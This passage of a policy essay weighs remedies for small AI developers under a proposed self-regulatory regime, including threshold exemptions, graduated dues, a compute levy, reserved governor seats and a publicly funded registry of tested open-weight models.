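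The newsletter's suggestions are sensible and inexpensive. Assessors would publish their waiting times and give written reasons when a model fails an assessment, and a developer that changes assessors could reuse valid evidence instead of repeating a year's work.

### Which remedies would help

Exempting developers below a threshold is the only remedy that removes the whole burden. It works well for companies whose models pose no serious risk but badly if a small company builds something dangerous. It also creates a sudden jump in costs at the threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that firms in France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, clustered just below that number. It estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above it.

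AI developers would have less reason to stay small under the FRONTIER Act. A company must spend $1 billion on AI development before it counts as a large frontier developer, and $5 million in compliance costs would be half a per cent of that, so few companies would limit their spending to avoid them. Giving companies longer to prepare after they cross the threshold would further weaken the incentive to stay below it.

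Graduated dues are worth having, mainly because equal dues would be unreasonable. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires certification assessors to reduce their fees for smaller companies. As the example showed, lower dues and fees barely change the internal cost of compliance.

Thomas's compute levy would spread the funding more widely. If computing sales were $500 billion a year, a levy of 0.02 per cent would raise $100 million, and a start-up that bought $10 million of computing would pay about $2,000. The levy would at least charge a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little. The statute would have to count computing that companies use in their own data centres, or the largest developers could escape much of the charge while their smaller rivals paid it on every purchase. Universities and small companies would also help fund a body in which they had no vote, although they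 would pay trivial amounts.

Reserved seats address the other kind of exclusion, being left out of rule-writing. Thomas reserves none of his elected industry seats for small developers, so a start-up would need the votes of its larger competitors. The holders of one or two reserved seats could not outvote the other governors, but they would see drafts early and could object while changes were still easy. The body should pay them for their time. It should also check who owns their companies, because large AI companies invest in smaller ones, and a governor from a start-up might be reluctant to oppose one of its major shareholders. At least one seat should go to a developer below the threshold, since those companies will face the rules later.

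Publicly funded testing has the best chance of reducing c. For open-weight models, Thomas proposes a registry of models that the supervisor has tested at public expense and cleared. If ten companies wanted to use the same model and each test cost $200,000, testing it separately would cost $2 million, and sharing one test would save $1.8 million. If a model failed, whoever submitted it could propose a fix and pay for another test. The public budget would need to grow, because CAISI's current $10 million would cover only 50 such tests even if it did nothing else.

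The registry would help less once a company changed the model, because Thomas would require an attestation about safeguards. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that even training on ordinary, harmless examples could make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. A small company that adapted a model for customer service might therefore weaken its safeguards by accident. To sign the attestation with confidence, the company would have to repeat some of the safety tests, which would bring back the cost the registry was meant to remove. The supervisor could reduce this cost by offering a free automated test for modified models and treating a company that passed as having met its duty.

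Many open-weight developers give their models away, so dues based on revenue would cost them little, but a capability test like the Forum's could still keep them out. Under Thomas's plan, companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervisor and take no part in the self-regulatory body. They could comment on the supervisor's draft rules, as anyone could, but they would have no vote on the safety tests that determine which models they may use.
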